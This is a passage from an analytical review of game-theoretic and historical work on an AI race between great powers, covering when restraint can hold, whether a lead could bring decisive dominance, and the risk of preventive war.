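where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718, and *m* is what they call decisiveness. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. As *m* grows, a small lead comes closer to guaranteeing victory.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because dropping a precaution raises a state's chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for states to know each other's strength. States that learn they are far apart may take more precautions, while states that learn they are nearly level may take fewer. The second effect is stronger only in very decisive races. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness about capabilities is safer when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher. For AI, this suggests that publishing capabilities would be risky if a lead of a few weeks could settle the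 contest, and helpful if luck or imitation could easily overturn such a lead.

In the model, there is a further danger when the losing state's tests can also cause the disaster. Both states then take fewer precautions, because a state that slows down bears the whole disadvantage while its rival shares the benefit.

The early history of the atomic bomb fits the argument about decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. Once the estimates narrowed and success looked likely, the United States worked in secret and spent heavily. It tested the first bomb in 1945 even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues had calculated that this was very unlikely, but some worried until the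 test was over.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also give four historical cases of how information affects races. The United States raced during the "missile gap" because it wrongly believed it was far behind. The United States also sped up its satellite programme after Sputnik showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival raced to match it. Most states that know they are far behind the nuclear powers don't try to catch up. These cases illustrate the theory but hardly test it, since each has other possible explanations. For example, states without nuclear weapons may fear sanctions more than losing a race.

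### When restraint can hold

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, give an exact condition for which of the two games the states are playing. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost, *c*, for the added risk. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

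(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the extra chance of winning that a country gains by accelerating alone, multiplied by the value of winning. If *c* is larger than that, the countries are in a stag hunt. Suppose the prize, *A* − *B*, is worth 10 and a country at the baseline pace has a 20% chance of winning against an accelerating rival. The game then becomes a stag hunt when *c* exceeds 3.

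In this model, mutual racing stays stable no matter how large *c* is. Both countries suffer the full harm as soon as one accelerates, so the second loses nothing more by joining in. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racers created more risk than one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion with another model, in which players race regardless of how large the shared catastrophe is. The general lesson is that fear of a catastrophe restrains a state only if holding back makes the catastrophe less likely.

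The RAND report also considers a race with many rounds, any of which might bring AGI. Countries benefit from ordinary AI progress in the meantime, and each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. Such threats work best when AGI still seems far off and steady development brings large benefits. If the prize outweighs the risk, restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, because there are fewer rounds of ordinary progress left to lose. The threats also work only if each country can tell when the other has accelerated.

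### Pausing out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a state might rationally pause even if it cares only about itself. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

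Four variables describe the contest between two states. The capability gap, Δ, is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard in resources such as computing power and research. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. The cost of uncontrolled ASI, *C*, is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of a safe win, and can be far greater than 1. The last variable, *σ*, is technological uncertainty.

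In the model, each state either pauses or races. A state that pauses takes every precaution and has no chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

A simplified example shows how the answer depends on *C*. The 15% comes from the preprint, and the other numbers are illustrative. Two equal states compete. Winning is worth 1, losing 0, and a catastrophe −*C*. If only one state races, it wins 80% of the time.

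- If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5.
- A state that races alone wins safely with probability 0.8 × 0.85 and causes a catastrophe with probability 0.8 × 0.15, so it gets 0.68 − 0.12*C*.
- A state that pauses alone wins 20% of the time but is exposed to its rival's catastrophe, so it gets 0.2 − 0.12*C*.
- If both race, each gets 0.425 − 0.15*C*.

| A state's expected payoff | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
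| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.56 | 0.20 | −0.52 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.08 | −0.28 | −1.00 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

When *C* is below 1.5, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 7.5, pausing is better whatever the rival does, because joining a rival's race adds more danger than the improved chance of winning is worth. Between those values the game is a stag hunt, and each state should do what it expects the other to do. At *C* = 2 a state should pause only if it is at least 73% confident that its rival will too, but at *C* = 4 about 26% is enough.

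The full model gives similar results for two equal states. With *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues put the two thresholds at about 1.6 and 8.9. Reducing *W* to 0.7 lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9, and raising *σ* to 0.2 with *W* still at 1 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2. A smaller prize or a less predictable race therefore makes pausing more attractive.

Once one state is ahead, the two can have different thresholds, and Roussel and colleagues distinguish four "worlds".

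| World | What happens | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe Harmony | Both states pause | Both fear a catastrophe enough to give up the chance of winning by speed |
| Preemption | Both race | Fear of the rival outweighs fear of a catastrophe, especially when the states are nearly equal |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | Both prefer a mutual pause but fear being the only one to pause |
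| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | The frontrunner can probably win safely, while the laggard's best chance is to cut corners |

The simplified example leaves out the Subversion world. With *W* at 1, *σ* at 0.1 and a capability gap of 0.2, the frontrunner would win about 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. For values of *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner would pause even if the laggard raced, and the laggard would race even if the frontrunner paused. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy a risky technology, reaches the more hopeful result that a laggard holds back until it has caught up if the rivalry is only moderate or the laggard is not very capable.

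Allowing *C* to exceed 1 is less of a departure from *Racing to the precipice* than Roussel and colleagues suggest, because low enmity in the older model also means that a disaster is much worse than losing. Their model's all-or-nothing choice between pausing and racing probably does more to create the Trust world. When teams can cut precautions gradually, each small cut can provoke another, which makes a mutual promise of full safety easier to erode.

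In the model, one state always wins eventually, even if both pause, so a "moratorium" means slow and perfectly safe development. This makes a pause look better than it might be in practice. A permanent ban, or a pause that produced no progress on safety, would have different payoffs. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible at all, but since one state always builds it, *σ* measures how much luck affects who wins.

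### Watching a rival and responding

States make choices throughout a race, not just at the start. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, and more likely as the gap grows. If the risk is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk, both racing and "pacing" (waiting for safety to catch up) are stable, and at high risk only pacing is. The worked example shows the same pattern, and finding it in such a different model makes it more credible. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, though even very fast progress doesn't rule out a race.

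*Racing to Ruin* models a race in which each firm can stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when its rival stops, both stop by a definite point, because each knows that the other will follow. If detection is slow, they can keep racing until disaster is certain. Trust also matters, since a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. When trust is very low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, and at intermediate levels the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. Faster detection can make things worse at first, because it encourages each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop.

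These results are compatible with the finding that knowledge is dangerous, because they concern a different kind of knowledge. In *Racing to the precipice*, teams learn how strong their rivals are but cannot respond to their rivals' moves. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms learn whether their rivals have stopped, and they can respond. A government might therefore be wise to hide how close it is to a breakthrough while making its restraint as visible as possible. That is difficult, because evidence that a state has paused may also reveal how far it has got. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a reason not to hide too much. If firms can keep new capabilities secret for a while, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder.

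In both models, firms lose only their profits in a disaster, although Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China. A government that also counted its citizens' lives among the losses should find pacing easier.

### How far to trust the models

Treating each state as a single actor leaves out some of the people who make the decisions. Roussel and colleagues concede that a president facing an election may care more about the next two years than about the country's long-term survival. Companies might gain a great deal from winning while bearing little of the harm from a catastrophe, so their private *C* could be lower than their country's. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries guide their firms' choices, which exaggerates how much control Washington or Beijing has.

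Leaders also act on their own estimate of *C*, which may be wrong or differ from their rival's. In the worked example, if one government puts *C* at 10 and the other at 1, the first pauses and the second races. A government that thinks domination by its enemy would be nearly as bad as extinction has a *C* close to zero, and warnings about extinction will do little to restrain it. If most leaders thought extinction hundreds of times worse than defeat and accepted the 15% figure, they ought to pause whatever their rivals did. Governments have not paused, which suggests that they doubt the danger or see defeat as a catastrophe in itself.

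Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration (in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic AI risks), and the safety institutes that followed. But their examples of government action date from 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration declared a race for dominance in its AI Action Plan. These examples are stronger evidence that officials have heard the warnings than that they would give up an advantage in response.

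Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% by judgement, drawing on the 2023 survey of AI researchers and an older survey that put the chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%. Neither survey measures the risk used in the model, which is how much danger racing adds compared with pausing. The results depend heavily on this number. If the risk in the worked example is 5%, racing dominates when *C* is below 6.5, and pausing dominates when *C* is above 27.5. At 30%, those thresholds fall to 0.25 and 2.5.

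States also need evidence to trust each other. In the middle range of the example, a state that cannot tell whether its rival has paused has to guess, and a wrong guess in either direction is harmful. Abraham and colleagues conclude that even states with a shared interest in restraint would need ways to check each other's promises. These checks would have to cover work inside laboratories as well as finished products. How well they could do so is a technical question that analyzing payoffs cannot answer.

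The size of the prize is another assumption. If winning brought only a modest benefit, with *W* at 0.2 instead of 1 and *σ* still at 0.1, then under Roussel and colleagues' formulas two equal states would pause whenever *C* was above about 1, whatever each expected the other to do. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on the belief that the loser would be at the winner's mercy.

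## Could a lead in AI give one state lasting dominance?

*Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave the standard account of the fear that the loser of an AI race would be at the winner's mercy. He defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages great enough to achieve "complete world domination". No state has ever had such an advantage, so the claim that AI could provide one needs a long argument.

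### What would count as decisive

According to *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, Bostrom also asked whether the leader would use its advantage to form a "singleton", a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems. A state could have the power to form one and choose not to.

An ordinary military edge can win particular wars without giving a state global dominance. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, as James Fearon notes in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), but did not put it in a position to dominate the world. Some people who want the United States to lead in AI ask for less than domination. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, writes of "robust military superiority",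 a phrase that *counter considerations on ai arms races* quotes alongside Bostrom's definition. Economic leadership does not bring dominance either. The United States has had the world's largest economy for more than a century but has not been able to give orders to Moscow or Beijing.

Being first is not enough for dominance either. Oscar Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the United States would not automatically become supreme by reaching superintelligence a week before China, because no threshold confers supremacy and the outcome depends on the size of the gap between them. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough to do so today, and that domination may require much more than the power to destroy. A state that could ruin its rival but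 would lose its own cities in return does not have a decisive advantage in any useful sense.

Delaney also distinguishes a decisive advantage from an "overwhelming" one, which would let the leader get its way while losing almost nothing. A leader that was sure to win but might lose one or two cities could still decide to leave its rival alone.

### The argument in five premises

The case that AI could bring such an advantage needs all of the following.

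1. One state gains a lead in AI.
2. AI systems take over much of the research that improves AI, and this widens the lead.
3. The leader turns its lead into military power before others catch up.
4. That power can overcome nuclear deterrents.
5. Rivals cannot steal or copy the technology in time.

If each premise had a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the conclusion would have about a 17% chance. Multiplying this way can mislead, since a single breakthrough might satisfy several premises at once, but it shows why someone can be fairly confident in each premise without being confident in the conclusion.

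### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose two states follow the same path of progress, one of them *L* months behind the other, and AI capability doubles every *d* months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month | Doubling every 2 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 1.2 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 4 months | 2 | 16 | about 400 |
| 12 months | 8 | about 4,100 | about 70 million |

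A four-month lead amounts to a factor of two at the slowest of these speeds and about 400 at the fastest. Bostrom likewise argued that if progress accelerates, a project that starts only slightly later can still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence.

The period of fast growth also has to last. Suppose capability starts doubling every two weeks, continues for three months and then hits a limit, such as a shortage of chips. A leader four months ahead finishes this burst about 90 times as capable as a rival that has not begun its own. It keeps that margin for one month, until the rival starts the same burst, and the rival catches up three months after that. The leader would have four months to do something irreversible, and its advantage would be shrinking for the last three.

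The formula compares whatever quantity is doubling, which might be the length of the tasks a system can complete, its score on a benchmark, or the computing power behind it. None of these is military power, so a 400-fold advantage could mean complete superiority in hacking but almost no advantage in building submarines.

### Getting ahead and pulling away

Leads in technology have usually been short. According to Bostrom, leading projects in the past were a few months to a few years ahead of their nearest rivals. The 2026 estimate that China lags by two to three months puts AI near the bottom of that range. If capability doubles every four months, the leader's systems would be only about 1.7 times as capable as those of a rival three months behind. However, released models are an imperfect guide to the size of a lead, because a laboratory can keep its best system for its own research.

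The boldest argument for a lasting American lead dates from 2024. In *the free world must prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that Chinese models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories. He thought better algorithms might soon give the United States an advantage equivalent to a cluster of chips ten or even a hundred times larger. But he expected the country to lose this advantage unless its laboratories got better at protecting their secrets, and he thought China could build power plants faster. Present evidence supports his worry about China more than his low opinion of its models.

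A short lead could grow into a long one only if AI sped up AI research. The spread of coding agents is weak evidence that this is happening, because engineers who get code sooner may still wait weeks for the chips they need to test an idea.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give a detailed argument that the effect would be large. The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. Once the AI total rivals the human one, research effort as a whole would grow at something like the AI rate. They think this would probably squeeze a century of technological progress into a decade or less. Their basic model is

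growth rate of technology = *α* × *S*^0.75 × *A*^(−2.4)

where *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology already reached and *α* is a constant. The 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, so a hundredfold increase in effort speeds up progress only about 32-fold. The −2.4 means that new ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use this equation for the whole economy. Applied to two rival states with the same level of technology, it implies that a state with 400 times its rival's research effort would advance about 90 times as fast. Research also needs laboratories and equipment, and if those don't grow, a correction that MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest reduces the 90 to about 23, which would still be an enormous advantage. But the last term in the equation favours the laggard. A state with technology twice as advanced as its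 rival's would need about nine times the research effort to grow at the same rate. The leader therefore widens its lead only while its research effort grows faster than the problems get harder.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the gap between states would become wide enough for one to dominate. They argue that no single step in capability need be decisive, even if very advanced AI would easily defeat today's AI. A state with AI at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 without being able to dominate one at level 29. They also point out that an intelligence explosion makes loss of control more likely, in which case no state would have a decisive advantage.

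### From research to weapons

Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive technological lead is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, which he credits with a 20-to-30-year lead in military technology, destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive.

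If AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress. But a lead of three months would equal only two and a half years, and armies seldom collapse because their equipment is two and a half years older than the enemy's. Aschenbrenner allows for this by supposing a faster intelligence explosion, in which a lead of only months separates roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones. The superhuman systems might disable an enemy's forces by hacking before anyone had built a new weapon.

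The coalition, though, won with weapons that factories had already built and its crews had already trained on. A brilliant design for a drone swarm is only a first step. According to Fearon, someone must still set up production lines, settle thousands of small decisions among people who want different things, and train an army to use the result. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report a similar view from Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it rather unlikely that advances in AI would quickly bring military dominance. On this view, military strength depends on having large numbers of the most important weapons.

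Robots that build more robots could shorten the delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such an "industrial explosion", but think it would begin fairly gradually because people would have to help build the first capable robots. A leader only a few months ahead could not wait for it.

Hacking is the most plausible short cut because it needs no factories. Fearon accepts that a state could greatly strengthen its conventional forces, at least for a while, if it could disable its enemy's communications and clear every intruder from its own. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. If both sides had the same tools, neither could be sure that its own systems would work in a war, and he thinks this might make starting one slightly less attractive.

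### Nuclear weapons

The premise that AI could overcome nuclear deterrents is probably the weakest of the five, though Aschenbrenner thinks it likely. He argues that better sensors could find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles in their silos, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile. He also mentions weapons that nobody has yet imagined.

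Fearon's chapter is the most thorough reply. He argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To undo that, AI would have to enable either a first strike that completely disarmed the enemy or a nearly perfect defence.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. It would involve thousands of machines and people, and nobody could rehearse it. If the target has 300 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of eliminating each one independently, the chance of eliminating all 300 is about 5%. At 99.9% per warhead it rises to 74%, which leaves about a one-in-four chance of losing at least one city. Real failures would tend to cluster, because an attacker that was wrong about the position of one submarine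 would miss every warhead on board.

The defender can also make the task harder, and many of the methods are cheap.

- Decoys multiply the number of targets.
- A commander who chooses routes by tossing a coin cannot be predicted, because the information doesn't exist until the coin lands.
- Equipment with no connection to outside networks is much harder to hack, and officers can authenticate orders with code tables printed on paper.
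- Submarines could hide in large inland lakes, out of reach of enemy navies.

Missile defence also can't stop bombs that arrive by other means. Russia's worries about American defences seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. A desperate government might smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities in advance, and Fearon observes that smugglers already move huge quantities of drugs across well-guarded borders.

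Fearon compares some claims about AI to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. For example, someone can simply assume an AI that can brainwash a country's generals. Fearon has no answer to such an AI, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in a world where it existed.

The best answer to Fearon is that a leader that did decades of military research in months might strike before its rival had adapted, since new submarines take many years to build. Fearon concedes that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against forces that had not changed, and that the rush to restore deterrence could itself be dangerous. But the leader would also need time to build sensors and drones, and its rival could introduce some countermeasures, such as decoys and paper codes, faster than the leader could build anything it needed. Delaney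 likewise thinks that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a whole arsenal, and that an attempt could leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

### Theft and imitation

New technologies usually spread. In a note published with Katja Grace's summary, Paul Christiano argues that small groups with a technical lead tend to sell or lease their technology, and that larger groups overtake them if they don't. He estimates that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. This is a good argument against domination by a single company, but a much weaker one against domination by a superpower. A country that produces a quarter of the world's output would only need to triple its output to match everyone else combined.

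Rivals can also catch up by stealing, since a spy who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gets the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of computer security on which only the highest level can withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state. They report that AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three in 2025, and that reaching level four or five would take much more than a few months of repairs. Even without spies, a competitor can recover part of a lead by training its own system on the answers of the leader's. Aschenbrenner agrees that China could catch up by stealing, which is why he stresses security so much. His case for American dominance therefore depends on security improvements that the laboratories had not made when he wrote.

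Theft takes time, though, and it doesn't provide chips. If capability were doubling every two weeks and a thief needed two months to put a stolen model to work, the leader's newest model would by then be about 20 times as capable as the stolen one. A thief would have to steal almost continuously to keep up with a leader moving that fast, so theft is most effective against a slow one. Delaney adds that China's shortage of computing power might keep it from competing even if both countries had the same models.

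### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until August 1949, so the Soviet Union could not retaliate in kind. That lead was about 16 times as long as China's estimated lag in AI. If sole possession of a revolutionary weapon were enough to dominate a rival, the United States should have been able to dominate the Soviet Union in those years.

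The American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 did not stop the Soviet Union from rejecting an American plan for international control of atomic energy, helping communist parties take power across Eastern Europe and blockading West Berlin for almost a year. The United States answered the blockade with an airlift. It also sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but the ones it sent could not carry atomic bombs.

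One reason is that the United States had not yet turned its lead in technology into a large arsenal. It had about 13 bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later. Commenters on Grace's summary disagreed about whether it could have won anyway. One thought that attacks on Soviet cities would have let it dominate the world, while another replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. In May 1949, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

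The monopoly also ended sooner than Americans expected. The Central Intelligence Agency had named mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. Soviet scientists had built a close copy of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, with help from Klaus Fuchs and other spies inside the American project.

American leaders might have done more with their nuclear lead in the 1940s if they had been willing to start a war. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that people are reluctant to risk everything they have for an even chance of doubling it, and that an artificial system might not be. A human government with a much larger and safer advantage might also be willing to use it, so American restraint in the 1940s is poor evidence of what a state would do if it were certain to win with few losses.

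The analogy is also limited because advanced AI might design better AI and build the factories to make it, whereas atomic bombs could do neither. The atomic monopoly is strong evidence that being first with a terrible weapon doesn't bring control over a large and determined rival, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that can speed up its own improvement.

### Losing without being conquered

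North Korea is Fearon's favourite example of what nuclear weapons can do. It has about 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, and before 1945 such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power. Its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion, but they have not given it much say in how the rest of the world is run.

A state that fell far behind in AI could end up in a similar position. Aschenbrenner thinks it plausible that the leader's economy would grow by tens of percent a year. Over a decade, an economy growing at 30% a year would grow about ninefold relative to one growing at 4%. The laggard would keep its borders and its missiles, but the leader would set the terms of trade, technology and perhaps the use of space. This would be a historic defeat for the laggard, but it would not give the leader a decisive strategic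 advantage as Bostrom defined it, because the laggard could still destroy the leader's cities.

Governments may fear losing great-power status almost as much as conquest. Delaney would count China as near-totally disempowered if it ceased to be a great power, and he sees about a 70% chance that Beijing would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to disempower China to that degree. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose argument Delaney is examining, also expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival alone builds superintelligence. Even if Fearon is right about submarines and decoys, a government that was falling behind might still consider attacking while it could.

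## How an AI race could lead to war between great powers

The approach of superintelligence could provoke a preventive war, in which a state attacks to stop a rival from becoming stronger, or a pre-emptive war, in which a state attacks because it thinks its enemy is about to attack. An AI race could also lead to war through a misjudgement in a crisis or a fight over Taiwan, even if nobody had planned to attack an AI project.

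### Why rational states fight

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agreed on how it would probably end could both do better by bargaining. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 0.1 from the fighting, win or lose. War is then worth 0.4 to each on average, so both would prefer an even split, which gives each 0.5. This makes it puzzling that such countries sometimes fight anyway.

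James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main explanations for why rational governments go to war. One is that governments know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and have reasons to bluff. The other is the commitment problem, in which a bargain both sides would prefer fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it later. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traced many such failures to large, rapid shifts in power. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (2025) applies both explanations to superintelligence and argues that the commitment problem is the more dangerous. Fearon himself doubts that AI could defeat nuclear deterrents.

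### The commitment problem

The numbers in this example are only illustrative. A state is about to decline relative to its rival. If it fights now, it wins with probability 0.5 and suffers damage worth 0.1, so war is worth 0.4 in this period and in each later one. If it keeps the peace, its rival can offer at most the whole prize, worth 1, for the present period. After that, the declining state will get nothing, because the rival will be strong enough to take everything.

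| Number of periods that count | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best peaceful deal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| War at a cost of 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| War at a cost of 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

War is the better choice if three or more periods count. Over five periods it gives each state 2.0, while an even split would give each 2.5. The rising state would promise that split, but once it is strong it has no reason to keep the promise, and both governments know this. They can therefore end up in a war that is worse for both than the split, even though neither has misjudged anything. If the cost is 0.5, as it might be in a nuclear war, war is never the better choice.

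The size of the shift matters too. If the declining state could still expect 0.2 in each later period, instead of nothing, war would leave it better off only if five or more periods counted.

A state with a decisive lead in AI would be an extreme case of the rising rival. Delaney finds it hard to imagine how the United States could bind itself beforehand, because once it had such a lead, other countries could no longer punish it for breaking its word. An American president also could not bind his successors, even if he were sincere.

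### When a preventive attack is likely

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), from RAND, is the most direct study of this danger and examines three scenarios in which states might attack over AGI. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes the four variables in RAND's version of the study: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what losses the attacker would suffer, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. An attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect these changes to come quickly and the first state to keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

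Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI might be able to attack without suffering much harm, while a state without it would be taking on a stronger enemy. If so, the danger might come less from a desperate China than from a United States that had just gained AGI and wanted to keep its monopoly.

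American analysts already discuss attacks on Chinese AI in public. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, the former White House official Jacob Stokes considers what the United States could do if China reached AGI first. In the passages TechRadar quotes, he lists missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous option, after sabotage and cyberattack, although TechRadar's headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, makes this sound like a recommendation. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, published in a Chinese state newspaper, compared such talk to terrorism, pointed out that both countries are nuclear powers, and treated the report as a sign of where official thinking in Washington might go. Even a think tank's list of options can therefore add to the fear that drives the security dilemma.

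Katzke and Futerman argue that a state can race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't know what superintelligence could do, don't know about the project, or are confident that they can win the race. Huge data centres and executives' public boasts make the first two conditions unlikely to last. The third may hold at present, since Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. However, a close race that gives the laggard less reason to attack also gives the leader more reason to cut corners on safety.

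The speed of AI progress also has a mixed effect on the risk of war. Delaney points out that very fast progress might give China no time to react, and very slow progress might never give the United States a decisive lead. Progress over months to years would probably give China both time to notice the change and a reason to act on it.

### Reasons to hold back

Leaders may not believe in superintelligence, which would give them less reason to fight. In the example above, if the shift in power never comes, the rival has to keep offering at least 0.4 in every later period to avoid a war. A leader who gives the shift a 50% chance should fight only if at least five periods count, and one who gives it a 10% chance only if at least 17 do. Scepticism may matter most in China, where, according to Delaney, doubts about language models are more common among influential people than in the United States.

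Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Telling leaders how powerful AI might become helps them prepare but also gives them a reason to attack. Keeping quiet would hardly be safer, because leaders who dismissed superintelligence would probably also dismiss the risk of losing control of it. Karl Mueller adds, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that a false belief can cause an attack. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons has as much reason to strike as one that is right.

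A RAND paper on past power shifts, whose abstract appears in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, concludes that uncertainty about AGI could make an attack more or less likely. It might make the pressure to attack especially strong, because the worst case is so bad, or it might discourage leaders from taking a great risk against a distant and unclear danger. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that being first brings smaller military gains than most people assume, because armies adapt and even perfect intelligence rarely brings an easy victory. Leaders who accepted this would be less tempted to attack.

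An attack may also set the rival back only briefly. Bombs can wreck a data centre, but engineers know how they built their models and can keep copies elsewhere. In the example, if the rival recovered after two periods, war would bring only 0.8, less than the 1 from keeping the peace. Clark reports that RAND's proposed remedy is to build many dispersed, hardened data centres instead of a few indispensable ones. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise put resilience ahead of winning the race. But a country that starts moving its chips into bunkers gives its rival a reason to attack before the bunkers are ready, while an attack would work better.

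The United States and China both have nuclear weapons. This is the strongest reason for restraint, but it holds leaders back only if they expect an attack to escalate. Suppose a strike on data centres has a one-in-four chance of leading to a nuclear war, with a loss of 0.5, and otherwise brings a loss of 0.1. The expected loss is 0.2, so the strike is worth 0.3 per period and is worthwhile if four or more periods count. A government might convince itself to strike by deciding that its rival would never risk its own cities over data centres.

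### Two earlier decisions

In the early 1960s the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme. President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be very dangerous, and in July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. A State Department study in 1964 argued that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power very little, because the United States could deter China with its vastly larger arsenal. It also argued that an attack would probably only delay the programme.

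That September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb a month later. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but China used uranium, so attacking the plants that worried them most might not have stopped the test.

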